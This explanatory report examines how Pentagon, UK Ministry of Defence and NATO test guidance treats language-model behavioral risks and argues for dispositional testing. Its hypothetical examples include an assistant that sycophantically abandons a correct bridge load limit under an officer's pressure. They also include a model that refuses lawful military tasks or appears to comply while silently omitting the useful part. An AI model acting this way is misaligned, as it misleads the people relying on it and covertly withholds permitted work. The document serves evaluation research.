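# How Defense AI Test Guidance Treats Language-Model Behavior

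## Behavioral risks, test metrics and the bodies that write the guidance

Language models generate text from patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. Armed forces use them to summarize reports, draft plans, search regulations and advise staff officers. Defense ministries have long had rules for who tests equipment before troops depend on it, under what conditions and against what standard. Those rules were developed for radars and vehicles, and later for software that sorts images. They are poorly suited to some language-model failures, because a model can invent a fact or defer to an officer who is wrong even when every component works and no enemy interferes. Such failures are behavioral risks, which come from how a model tends to act.

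Four bodies publish guidance that bears on the behavioral risks of language models: the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO. It is unclear whether any of them requires militaries to test what a model tends to do, or only to measure how often it is right. The question is becoming more pressing as adoption speeds up. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing US national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the agencies are also to assure that fielded systems are "robust, steerable, controllable". Measuring how often a model is right reveals little about whether it is steerable, because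 steerability is a matter of behavior.

### Four behaviors

A hallucination, which the US standards agency NIST calls confabulation, is a false or unsupported output that a model presents as if it were true. For example, a model's summary of twelve patrol reports might include a mortar position that no patrol saw. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines the term in its glossary as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The invented mortar position fits this definition because the patrol reports were the source. The definition applies less clearly to a fluent false answer when the question came with no document. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) has no glossary entry for hallucination, but warns in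 paragraph 37 that "credibly incorrect outputs" may mislead operators into poor decisions.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user even when doing so means saying something false or giving bad advice. For example, a logistics officer might ask whether a bridge will carry a 60-ton tank, and the assistant correctly answers that the limit is 40 tons. The officer wrongly insists that the figure is out of date, and the assistant apologizes and endorses the crossing.

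Bias, in the sense that matters most for a deployed assistant, is a systematic lean in a model's outputs that the facts of the case do not support. A personnel tool might write weaker promotion summaries for women than for men with the same service record. (Statisticians and test engineers use the word in other senses too.)

A value conflict arises when values or limits that a developer trained into a model interfere with a lawful military task. For example, a planning cell might ask for help matching munitions to a lawful target, and a model trained to avoid aiding violence might refuse. The model might also appear to comply but leave out the useful part, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

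These behaviors show up differently in testing. A tester can often check a hallucination against a document. Sycophancy appears only when a user has a view the model can defer to, and bias usually appears only across many cases. A value conflict may involve no wrong answer, because a refusal is neither true nor false.

### What accuracy, precision and recall measure

The usual test metrics come from classification, where a model labels each item "yes" or "no" and someone already knows the right labels. Suppose a model searches 1,000 aerial images for missile launchers, and 50 of the images show one. The model flags 60 images and is right about 40 of them. That gives 40 true positives (TP), 20 false positives (FP), 10 false negatives (FN), the launchers it missed, and 930 true negatives (TN).

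- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 970 / 1,000 = 97%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 40 / 60 = 67%
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 40 / 50 = 80%

Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of launchers that the model found. Testers need both because accuracy alone can be misleading. In this example, a model that never flagged anything would still be 95% accurate.

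The Department of Defense defines all three metrics along these lines. It defines accuracy as a percentage of correct outputs "over a specific dataset", so the same model can score differently on a different set of questions. All three metrics also need an answer key. A language model's two-page assessment of an enemy's intentions has no obvious answer key, though a tester can break it into separate claims and mark each.

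### Two assistants with the same score

A capability is what a model can do under favorable conditions. An accuracy score is how often its outputs matched the known right answers on a particular test. A tendency, or disposition, is what a model is inclined to do across a class of situations, including those in which it could do otherwise. That last condition is the most important part of the definition. The assistant in the bridge example could give the load limit, since it had just done so.

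To illustrate the difference, suppose two assistants each answer 900 of 1,000 factual questions correctly. The tester then objects to every correct answer ("I'm fairly sure that's wrong") and records the assistant's final answer.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before any objection | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Right answers abandoned after the objection | 18 | 360 |
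| Share of right answers abandoned | 2% | 40% |
| Right answers that remain | 882 (88.2%) | 540 (54%) |

The ordinary accuracy test cannot tell these assistants apart. With the objections added, one loses less than two points and the other loses thirty-six.

The final figures, 88.2% and 54%, are also accuracy scores, so accuracy can measure sycophancy if the test includes the objection. Dispositional testing, also called propensity evaluation, uses this approach. The tester keeps the task the same, varies the situation (pressure, incentives, the user's stated view), and compares how often the model shows a tendency.

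A realistic sample of everyday use can hide the difference between the two assistants. If users wrongly object to only one right answer in ten, the first assistant's overall accuracy is 89.8% and the second's is 86.4%. That 3.4-point gap looks like ordinary variation between products, and a buyer might accept it in exchange for speed or a lower price. Yet the second assistant still abandons a right answer four times in ten when a user objects, and senior users with firm views may well object most often on the decisions that matter most.

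A good test would also include cases where the user objects and is right. An assistant that never changed its answer would look perfect in the table above, even though it would be useless to an officer who had caught a real mistake.

### Developmental testing, operational testing and assurance

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, when faults are cheap to fix. In the United States, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees it. Under paragraph 2.2 of the manual, the under secretary approves the developmental test strategy for one category of major program. For other programs under oversight, the under secretary advises the official who decides whether the program goes ahead. Practitioners also have a guidebook on AI-enabled systems, which the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates to February 27, 2025.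 Jordan and Sparrow (2025) presented the guidebook in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the Pentagon. They argued that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI systems, so testers must characterize capabilities, limits and risks beyond the conditions they tried. They described a trustworthy model as one that does its job well, will "dependably not do undesirable things", and has users who employ it correctly. The quoted phrase comes close to describing a tendency. They listed generative AI, which includes language models, among the topics planned for a second edition.

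Operational testing checks whether a military unit can do its work with the system under realistic conditions. Operational test agencies run it, separately from the developer. The Department of Defense requires them to hold back an independent set of test data that developers never see, and to evaluate the AI model as part of the whole system, including its users. They also evaluate whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior (paragraph 3.3.a.(3)(f)). Sycophancy makes this difficult to test because sycophantic behavior looks like agreement to a mistaken user.

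Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system before and during its use. Besides test results, it includes records of training data, hazard analyses and monitoring in service. The UK Ministry of Defence says that confidence in a system "must be commensurate with the reliance placed upon it" (paragraph 6). It also accepts that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable, and that a team may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces (paragraphs 207 and 208). To make that argument for the second assistant, a team would need to compare its 40% with how often a junior staff officer backs down in front of a colonel, a figure few programs are likely to have.

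### Who can compel what

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has the most direct control over testing in the Pentagon. Its AI manual is one of five under DoDI 5000.98, an instruction that applies to every Pentagon component, according to the office's web page, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. The heads of the military departments and agencies follow the manual's procedures through their program managers and test agencies (paragraph 2.7). The office has the most control over programs on a test oversight list. Those programs must follow its procedures for review and approval of test documents (paragraph 3.9), and the director rules on any exception (paragraph 2.1). The manual does not apply to generative AI, which leaves a large gap in the office's power over language-model testing.

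A manual in this system is binding but ranks fairly low. The Department of War's *DoW Instruction 5025.01* (2026) sets out the ranking. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since late 2025, so its older and newer documents carry different names.) A directive sets policy at the level of the Secretary or Deputy Secretary and contains no procedures. An instruction sets policy within one senior official's field. A manual gives detailed procedures for carrying out that policy. Guidebooks are outside the ranking. According to Jordan and Sparrow, instructions and manuals cover what the department requires, and guidebooks cover how to do it.

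CDAO works mostly by advice. Under paragraph 2.6 of the test manual, it leads on AI assurance strategy, sets policy on how to define testable requirements, and issues "guidance, methodologies, and best practices" for testing AI. Nothing in that paragraph lets it reject a program's test plan. Its toolkits are voluntary, meaning that a program can choose whether to use their methods. However, a binding document can give a toolkit some force. The manual requires a test strategy to show how the system aligns with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and it refers programs to CDAO's Responsible AI Toolkit for the specifics (paragraph 4.1.a.(8)). A program manager who ignored the toolkit would need another way to meet that requirement.

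The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 is a different kind of directive from the American one. Part 1 sets out direction that all ministry staff must follow throughout a system's life, and Part 2 gives guidance on how to comply. Part 1 covers large language models used in, for instance, personnel applications. Staff must take an operational system out of use if its behavior goes outside acceptable bounds (paragraph 91), and teams must use contracts to require suppliers to demonstrate competence (paragraph 200). A project that cannot meet a requirement can tailor it after assessing the risk, and the cover note describes the publication as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state".

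NATO has the least power to compel, because it is an alliance of sovereign states and each member buys and tests most of its own equipment. Its strategies record what governments have agreed to pursue, but program managers answer to national rules, so NATO influences testing largely through those rules. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its AI principles as closely aligned with NATO's, and in 2024 it expected the certification standard under development at NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to inform later editions of JSP 936 (paragraphs 109 and 110).

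### "Must", "should" and "may"

How binding a document is depends on both its rank and its verbs, and the United States and Britain define one of those verbs differently. The American definitions come from the Department of War's *DoW Issuance Style Guide* (2025), and the British ones from the preface to JSP 936.

| Word | Pentagon issuances | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| must | The action is mandatory | The action is compulsory |
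| should | Required unless there is a justifiable reason not to act | Recommended good practice, to apply as far as possible |
| may | Optional or conditional | No definition |

"Should" is therefore stronger in American guidance than in British guidance. An American program must give a reason for departing from a "should", while a British team must consider the step and apply it where it can. The style guide came out eleven months after the test manual, so it is good evidence of house usage but does not prove the word's intended meaning in the manual. It also applies only to formal issuances, so a "should" in a CDAO toolkit, which is not a formal issuance, is still advice.

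The choice of verb can determine whether a test happens. Under the American manual, a program's test strategy must include metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall" (paragraph 4.1.a.(5)), while testing of the model itself may include tracking its bias (paragraph 3.2.b.(2)(b)). The June 2026 presidential memorandum uses the older "shall", which the Department of War tells its own writers to replace with "must" or "will". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes a passage from the memorandum under which agencies shall use testing and related measures to assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of AI systems. The passage makes testing mandatory, but none of the listed properties is a behavioral tendency, though "reliability" might be interpreted broadly enough to cover one.

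### Three positions

Performance evidence is probably enough for an image classifier, but it can understate a serious tendency in a language model. In the diluted sample above, the effect of one such tendency shrank to 3.4 points. The argument for relying on performance is that a tendency that matters will cause errors, a realistic test will catch those errors, and testers need not worry about a tendency that never causes any. The UK Ministry of Defence comes close to this view in paragraph 60. It concedes that explaining an individual machine-learning decision can be impossible, then concludes: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems."

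Someone could accept that difficulty and still argue that existing duties already cover tendencies, if testers read them properly. British teams must demonstrate a system across its operational design domain, the conditions and uses for which its designers intended it, including "realistic edge cases" (paragraph 170). An officer who is confident but mistaken is surely an edge case for an advisory assistant. The American manual's rule on metrics also requires an explanation of how a program will derive additional metrics for its mission. The rate of abandoned answers could be one of these, at least for systems that the manual covers.

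Advocates of separate dispositional tests disagree with both positions and want a requirement that names those tests. They can accept that a careful reader would find the duty in the existing text, but they doubt that a program office with a deadline will read so carefully. Testers who are free to choose the edge cases will tend to choose ones with known correct answers, and they will probably run few tests of pressure from the user if the requirement doesn't mention it.

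## The Pentagon's operational test manual and its exclusion of generative AI

DoD Manual 5000.101, the Pentagon operational test office's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, excludes generative AI from all of its procedures in paragraph 1.1.b. It is probably where most people would first look for a Pentagon rule on testing a language model's tendencies. The manual took effect on December 9, 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, and many of its procedures are mandatory for the systems it does cover.

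The same paragraph leaves out reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes instead of showing it right answers. Chat assistants arguably fall outside the manual both because they are generative AI and because developers commonly use reinforcement learning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The manual centers on supervised learning (paragraph 1.1.a.(5)), in which people label the training examples with the right answers. A typical example is a classifier trained on labeled images to detect missile launchers. The labels also provide the correct answers needed to compute the usual metrics.

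The Department of Defense explained the exclusion briefly, calling supervised learning "the most mature area" for operational test procedures and promising to update the manual when procedures for the excluded kinds of AI mature. The exclusion therefore reflects the state of test methods, and nothing in the text suggests that the department thought generative AI less risky. The department set no date for the update and did not explain how to tell when the procedures are mature.

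The office had some grounds for caution. Three months earlier, a research team it sponsored had published *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (Freeman, Adams and colleagues, 2024). A test harness is software that feeds inputs to a model, then collects and scores the outputs. The team found that building one for ordinary classifiers was fairly straightforward software engineering. It described the testing of language models as "nascent" and found that a harness for them needed more research on metrics, data sets and how to weigh results from tasks whose aims may compete. A manual that binds every Pentagon component is a poor place for methods that may be obsolete in a year. But test methods also mature because programs have to use them. In the meantime, a program manager who fields a language model gets no AI-specific procedures from the office.

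Language models remain subject to operational testing despite the exclusion. Paragraph 1.1.b does not limit the manual's parent instruction, DoDI 5000.98, which covers operational testing in general, or its companion manual, DoDM 5000.96, which covers software. For a language-model program that falls under those documents, the exclusion removes only the AI-specific guidance.

The manual is harder to apply to systems that combine generative AI with other kinds of AI. Suppose a classifier picks out vehicles in drone video and a language model writes up the results for a commander. The manual covers the classifier, and paragraph 3.2.b.(3)(a) requires testers to evaluate how the classifier interacts with the rest of the system, including people. On a natural reading, testers would have to check whether the write-up reports the detections correctly, but not what the language model does when the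 commander disputes them.

### The test procedures, and which of them are mandatory

The manual's procedures start by requiring a program to have a data plan that separates four datasets (paragraph 3.2.b.(1)). Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. Developers and testers share the third, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Developers never see the fourth, the independent test dataset, which shares no items with the others. It must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike those in training, to show whether the model performs well under changed conditions. The program manager must also appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data (paragraph 3.7.a.(4)).

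These rules would be difficult to apply to a commercial language model. Its developer may have trained it on much of the public internet, and testers cannot rule out that it saw the test items unless they can search the training data. The manual tells program managers to secure access to that data (paragraph 3.7.a.(2)), but a vendor may refuse. Testers can write new questions instead, but if the model runs on the vendor's servers, the developer receives each question the first time a tester uses it. Keeping the questions private then requires either contract terms that protect them or a copy of the model hosted by the government.

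Testers next choose metrics. Besides accuracy, precision and recall, paragraph 3.1.b.(1) lists robustness against adversarial inputs, meaning inputs designed to fool the model. Testers must also define what counts as enough testing (paragraph 3.3.b). One example in the manual is checking whether the test data contains the combinations of conditions that occur in real operations. Three kinds of weather and four kinds of vehicle make twelve pairs, so a dataset that contains six of them has 50% coverage. Freeman and colleagues applied this kind of measure to radio signals. A dataset with a narrowed range of frequencies covered 17.5% of the two-way combinations, while one with the full range covered all of them. A language model accepts any text, so a tester first has to decide which features of a conversation, such as whether the user has stated an opinion, count as conditions.

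Each program must then supply a model card, a short document describing the model's purpose, its performance under various conditions and its limits (paragraph 4.1.a.(4)). A card could report how often a model gives way to a user who is wrong, but the manual does not require that figure.

The human-machine measures in paragraph 3.3.a.(3) address behavior more directly. Testers evaluate how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly and how often it performs unintended ones. They also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret its actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether "confidence" exists between user and system. Predictability is a useful measure because a user who can predict what a model will do must have some grasp of its tendencies. Confidence is a weaker measure because the text does not distinguish warranted from unwarranted confidence.

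Testers must characterize emergent behavior as the system learns and changes (paragraph 3.2.b.(3)(f)). The glossary defines emergent behavior as unexpected patterns that arise from interactions of simple components and that nobody explicitly programmed. Sycophancy might fit that definition, but the requirement covers systems that keep learning from their input data, and many language models stay fixed between updates.

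| Procedure | Paragraph | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for training, validation and test data | 3.2.b.(1) | must |
| Datasets that represent real operations | 3.2.b.(1)(a) | should |
| Withholding test data for independent tests | 3.8.b | must |
| Metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall | 4.1.a.(5) | must |
| Model cards and data cards | 4.1.a.(2) and (4) | must |
| Tests of the AI model alone, including its bias and instability | 3.2.b.(2) | may |
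| Tests of the model with its users and other components | 3.2.b.(3)(a) | must |
| Characterizing emergent behavior | 3.2.b.(3)(f) | must |
| Collecting data on effectiveness and suitability | 3.3.a | must |
| Using human-machine measures to inform that evaluation | 3.3.a | will |

("Will" is not a soft verb here, since it too replaces the old "shall".)

The table uses "may" only once, for tests of the model on its own, which makes those tests optional. A tester who wanted to ask a language model the same question a thousand times, with a different user opinion each time, would most naturally do so at that stage, before the model goes into a larger system. That test would be optional even if the office deleted paragraph 1.1.b. The mandatory tests of the whole system could still show that the model's answers shift with the user's opinion, but they involve real users and realistic missions,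 so they are slower and yield far fewer trials.

The manual touches on two of the behaviors that matter for language models, hallucination and bias. Test plans must account for conditions that may push a system outside its expected bounds, with hallucinations as one example (paragraph 4.1.b.(1)), although generative AI systems, which are best known for hallucinating, are out of scope. Evaluations also draw on the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI. The glossary defines one of these, "equitable", in terms of fairness and lack of bias. The manual does not mention sycophancy or value conflicts.

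### No published update, and a smaller office

As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have published a revision of the manual or a supplement on generative AI. The Department of Defense (2025) completed a developmental test guidebook for autonomous systems in September 2025, and Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reported another new manual the following March, so a general freeze on test guidance does not explain the absence.

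An update to the manual may come as part of a wider rewrite. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March, DOT&E said it would work with its partners to "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals". To speed up acquisition, the office wanted to merge contractor, developmental and operational tests and use data from a system's whole life. It did not mention generative AI as a reason for the rewrite. Outside pressure has also been about process. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, made 13 recommendations for revising defense test policy to involve testers in acquisition planning, make testing more iterative and draw on continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of them.

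The annual report contains little about language models. Its introduction and executive summary describe AI in general terms, as one of several fast-moving technologies, including hypersonics and directed energy, and no program chapter is about a language model. The closest thing to an AI test product is a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing the survivability of AI systems. DOT&E called surveys "often the only means" to evaluate human factors such as usability, workload and frustration. Surveys suit those questions but are a poor way to detect sycophancy, because users may well give high marks to an assistant that agrees with them.

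The office's test oversight list held 173 systems at the end of September 2025. A program can qualify because of its cost, because Congress or the department has a strong interest in it, or because it provides or enables a critical warfighting capability. An inexpensive assistant on a commercial license could therefore qualify on grounds other than cost. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had counted 378 AI use cases by February 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Use cases and listed systems are different units, but the figures suggest that much of the Pentagon's AI never comes under the office's oversight.

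Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also cut nearly 100 of the office's civilian posts in 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Pentagon said the cuts were meant to save money, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). In June 2026, GAO found that the reductions since May 2025 "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", and that the staff who follow individual programs had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Scanlon's *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quoted the auditors' warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

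GAO's finding concerned weapon systems in general, but the cuts are directly relevant to the manual because writing the missing procedures requires people who understand both operational testing and language models. DOT&E urged the Pentagon in the annual report's chapter on resources to recruit and keep people with AI skills.

Outsiders will also find it harder to follow the office's work, because by August 2026 it had taken all public reports off its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that month that transparency about the safety and effectiveness of major weapons was among the office's most important functions, according to Terrill. The public may never see the results of any language-model evaluation the office does now.

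### What testers have produced in the meantime

The Pentagon's developmental testing side took up generative AI first, though cautiously. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) introduces generative AI in about a page and describes testing of such models as "still in its infancy". The page identifies one difficulty that classifiers rarely present, which is that people use language models for tasks nobody trained them to do. Testers may therefore need to find out which other tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it does the specified one.

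The guidebook's general advice on machine learning is more useful for behavioral risks than its page on generative AI. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, because a learned model can fail badly at points scattered through its normal range of use. Engineers know that an aircraft's handling changes abruptly near the speed of sound, but for most learned models no theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur. The guidebook suggests looking for them with sequential red-teaming, in which testers use each result to choose the next attempt.

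The Pentagon wants commanders to be able to rely on AI systems to avoid undesired actions, so one guidebook recommends that test strategies include ways to characterize a system's "potential for undesired behaviors". This comes very close to dispositional testing, because a potential for behavior is more than a record of past errors. But the recommendation is not binding, and the passage names no particular behavior. For risks specific to generative AI, the guidebook refers readers to a NIST profile.

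The harness project examined language models in more detail. Freeman and colleagues argued that testers must go "beyond correctness" and look for bias, leaks of private information and unsafe or unethical output. They sorted language-model tests into three groups: quality (understanding, reasoning, generation and factuality), safety (explainability, robustness, security and privacy, ethics, fairness and toxicity) and performance (speed). None of these subcategories covers deferring to a user or refusing a legitimate task.

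Two of the safety tests nonetheless work like dispositional tests. To test fairness, a tester changes the gender in a prompt and checks whether the answer changes when it should not. To test robustness, the tester rewords the prompt and checks that the answers stay similar. To test for sycophancy as well, the tester would need only to vary the opinion the user states.

The team then searched for benchmarks, standard sets of test items with a scoring method, to fill each category. For answering open questions, they listed twelve factuality benchmarks but found none for understanding or reasoning. For information retrieval, which is similar to a staff officer searching regulations, they found no benchmarks in any of the six safety categories. Many more benchmarks exist now than in 2024, so these gaps mainly show what was available to the office when it wrote the manual.

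Some of the available metrics were also a poor fit. To score summaries, the team pointed to ROUGE, which measures how much a model's text overlaps with a reference text. A summary of twelve patrol reports that matches the reference almost word for word but adds a mortar position no patrol saw will still score well. Members of the team, whose earlier work the office had sponsored, returned to the problem in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Mayer, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025). In these slides from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, they noted that aggregate metrics give a limited understanding of a model's behavior, and they called for new metrics and for tests in specific operational contexts.

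The most practical proposals come from *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), published in the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA). O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center who now works for a contractor, described a gap between defense testing and testing elsewhere. Since 2009, the operational test office has expected designed experiments, in which testers choose conditions systematically and run enough trials to support a statistical conclusion. Universities and AI companies mostly run benchmarks and report the share of items a model passed. O'Brien counted the 2024 manual among the documents that set the defense standard, even though it excludes the LLM-enabled systems the paper covers.

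The paper treats sycophancy as a test condition. For an assistant that answers from a fixed set of documents, O'Brien recommended a statistically useful sample of four kinds of prompt:

- prompts whose correct answer is "no"
- prompts that contain a false assertion, so that the model has to contradict the user
- prompts that turn on a negation such as "except" or "other than"
- prompts whose answer is not in the documents, so that the model should say it does not know

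A tester might ask which route a 60-ton tank should take over a bridge, in wording that assumes the bridge can bear it. A good answer would correct the premise before discussing routes. O'Brien also suggested asking "Are you sure?" after an answer to see whether the model abandons a correct one. The fourth kind of prompt directly measures hallucination, because the testers know that the documents contain no answer.

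Larger samples make these tests more precise. If a model goes along with 40 of 100 false assertions, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from roughly 30% to 50%. With 360 of 900, it narrows to about 37% to 43%. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and interchangeable, and O'Brien warned that language-model tests often break both assumptions. Trials are not independent if earlier questions remain in the conversation and affect later answers. They are not interchangeable if they mix easy and hard cases. A model might give way to 5% of mild objections and 75% of firm ones. A test with equal numbers of each would give a rate of 40%, while a test with nine mild objections for every firm one would give 12%, so neither figure means much unless the tester also reports the mix.

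Scoring is also a problem. Many developers have a second language model grade the first one's answers, which is fast and cheap but can be inaccurate. Suppose 10% of an assistant's answers are bad, and the grading model catches 80% of those but wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. The measured failure rate will be 12.5%, and more than a third of those failures will be false alarms. O'Brien preferred a jury of human experts for tasks that call for judgment. That is sensible for a few hundred summaries, but the cost rises quickly in a dispositional test that repeats each task under many conditions. A sycophancy test can often avoid the problem, since checking whether an answer changed from 40 tons to 60 takes no expertise.

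O'Brien's reliance on designed experiments seems to conflict with the developmental guidebook, which warns that such experiments tend to overestimate how predictable a learned model is. A tester who measures performance at two temperatures assumes that it varies smoothly between them, but a learned model's performance may not. This interpolation problem matters less for many behavioral conditions, which have no midpoint to estimate. For example, a user either has or has not stated a wrong opinion. Small changes in wording can still alter the result, so a tester would need many phrasings of each objection. Testers can then use designed experiments to estimate how often a tendency appears, and red-teaming to look for the worst cases.

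The office had a good reason to wait in December 2024, but that reason is weaker now, at least for sycophancy and for hallucination in systems that answer from known documents, because testers have workable procedures for both. It still applies to value conflicts and to open-ended work such as planning, where answers can't be checked against a document. O'Brien addressed value conflicts only by noting that some systems decline certain requests by design. O'Brien also cautioned that the number of possible conditions soon exceeds what anyone can test, even for a simple system.

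O'Brien did not propose a pass mark, which has to come from a requirement because no test method can supply one. An evaluator who finds that an assistant endorses 12% of false assertions still needs to know whether the program should have aimed for 1% or 20%. CDAO is responsible for policy on testable requirements for AI.

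## The Chief Digital and AI Office's frameworks and generative AI toolkit

CDAO gives each team that builds or buys a system a structured set of questions and asks more of riskier projects, but it leaves the team to set most of the standards for an acceptable answer. Each component of the department, such as the Army or a defense agency, keeps its own governance and decides who reviews the answers.

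CDAO took this approach before it had a toolkit for generative AI. According to a spokesperson quoted by DefenseScoop, its 2023 interim guidance urged components to adopt "robust governance processes" and document the risks of each use, rather than ban the tools outright. The department's Guidelines and Guardrails memorandum, which the toolkit puts into practice, also addresses components and leaves them to write their own rules. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) calls for testing in a controlled environment and cites CDAO's earlier Responsible AI Toolkit. The U.S. Marine Corps used the risks in the Guidelines and Guardrails memorandum to define which kinds of generative AI its guidance covers.

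Local control helps because a logistics command knows better than a central office which mistakes would hurt it. But it also means two services can test the same model in different ways and have no common figure to compare.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense set up Task Force Lima inside CDAO in August 2023 to study generative AI across the department. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists "limited test and evaluation techniques," along with hallucinations and security flaws, among the problems that constrain deployment. The task force recommended placing test teams inside pilot projects and gave CDAO the lead in finding and adopting new test methods, with the operational test office in a supporting role.

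The operational test office left generative AI out of a binding manual until methods matured. On December 11, 2024, two days after that manual took effect, CDAO responded to the same problem by publishing advice that teams could use at once. Advice is easier to correct than a binding rule, which is an advantage when methods change every few months, but it is also easier to ignore.

The task force wanted the department to rely on commercial solutions and reserve its own research for cases where those fall short of military needs. That approach probably works well for hallucination, since banks and hospitals also want models that don't invent facts. It works less well for a model that refuses to help with lawful targeting, because few civilian customers will object to such refusals.

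### The four test frameworks

CDAO (2024) announced a set of test frameworks in May 2024, seven months before the generative AI toolkit. They cover AI in general and divide testing into four kinds, which CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a set of slides, defines in a line each:

- Model testing evaluates and documents a model and its data across "performance dimensions" that depend on the system and the mission.
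- Systems integration testing checks whether the model works reliably and securely inside a larger system.
- Human systems integration testing evaluates how well the system helps people understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out missions.
- Operational testing puts the system through representative missions in a realistic environment, against realistic adversaries.

A test of sycophancy could fit under model testing or human systems integration testing. The definition of the latter almost requires one, because an assistant that endorses an officer's mistaken load limit has not helped that officer make an informed decision. But a team could also evaluate the assistant's help by timing how fast officers finish a task and asking whether they liked the assistant, and a sycophantic assistant might do well on both measures.

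CDAO hoped at the time to strengthen its advice, and its slides list "implementing best practices as policy" as a way to empower testers. The Department of Defense included a section on the frameworks in its 2025 developmental test guidebook. This spread the frameworks further but did not make them binding.

CDAO's general advice remains broad. In July 2026, its website included self-assessment questions asking AI project teams whether they had chosen performance metrics "relevant to both the task and operational context," had tools to monitor performance continuously, and tested components both separately and together. A hurried team could answer yes to the question about metrics after running a factual quiz on logistics, though a careful one could read it as a reason to measure how an assistant responds to a confident senior officer.

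### How the Generative AI Toolkit works

The toolkit is a generative AI version of the Responsible AI Toolkit, which CDAO released in November 2023 to help staff apply the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. According to CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the new toolkit keeps the older one's structure and much of its content, changes or adds some questions, and lists 33 more tools. Teams work through it in stages, from the first idea for a product to its use in the field.

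The first task is to decide whether the project needs generative AI. A unit that wants to look up the current version of a regulation may do better with an ordinary search engine, which can't make up a document, though it can return the wrong one. This suitability assessment is the toolkit's simplest protection against behavioral risks, because a project that chooses another technology avoids most of them. Task Force Lima also called it "imperative" that leaders use generative AI only where it is well suited.

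Teams then write statements of concern, which record what could go wrong with a particular project so that the team can track each concern and connect it to a requirement or a test. In the bridge example, a team might write that the assistant could endorse a wrong load limit because a user insists on it. The team could then set a maximum for the share of correct limits that the assistant abandons after an objection, and assign someone to check it.

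This is how dispositional testing would most easily enter a project under CDAO's approach, but it depends on someone on the team thinking of the behavior early. A team that has seen a chatbot invent a citation will probably write a statement about hallucination. Far fewer people have noticed an assistant agreeing with them when they were wrong, because the agreement feels like confirmation that they were right.

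Stage 5 contains the test questions, some of which CDAO tagged [GATE]. In project management, a gate is a checkpoint that a project has to clear before it moves on. The gates here include performance, robustness and calibration. The toolkit has questions elsewhere on hallucination, bias and users' overreliance on a system, but none of the gates covers how a model responds to pressure from its user.

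The gates in this toolkit are also optional, because CDAO tells users that they may "pick and choose" from the contents. A tag can show a team which questions CDAO considers most important, but it can't stop a project whose team skipped them. A component could make the gates mandatory for itself by writing them into its own rules, or a program manager could make them mandatory for a vendor by putting them into a contract, but they would remain optional for everyone else.

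The robustness gate could most easily cover sycophancy. Testers usually check robustness with typing errors, rewordings or deliberate attacks, but the answer also should not change because a user states a mistaken opinion about a bridge. A team that included such opinions in its robustness tests would be running a dispositional test.

### What the calibration gate measures

Item 5.1.13, the calibration gate, covers whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration is closer to a behavioral tendency than accuracy is, because a model can be habitually overconfident in any subject.

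Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions and attaches a confidence figure to each answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 480 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 400 | 240 | 60% | 0 points |

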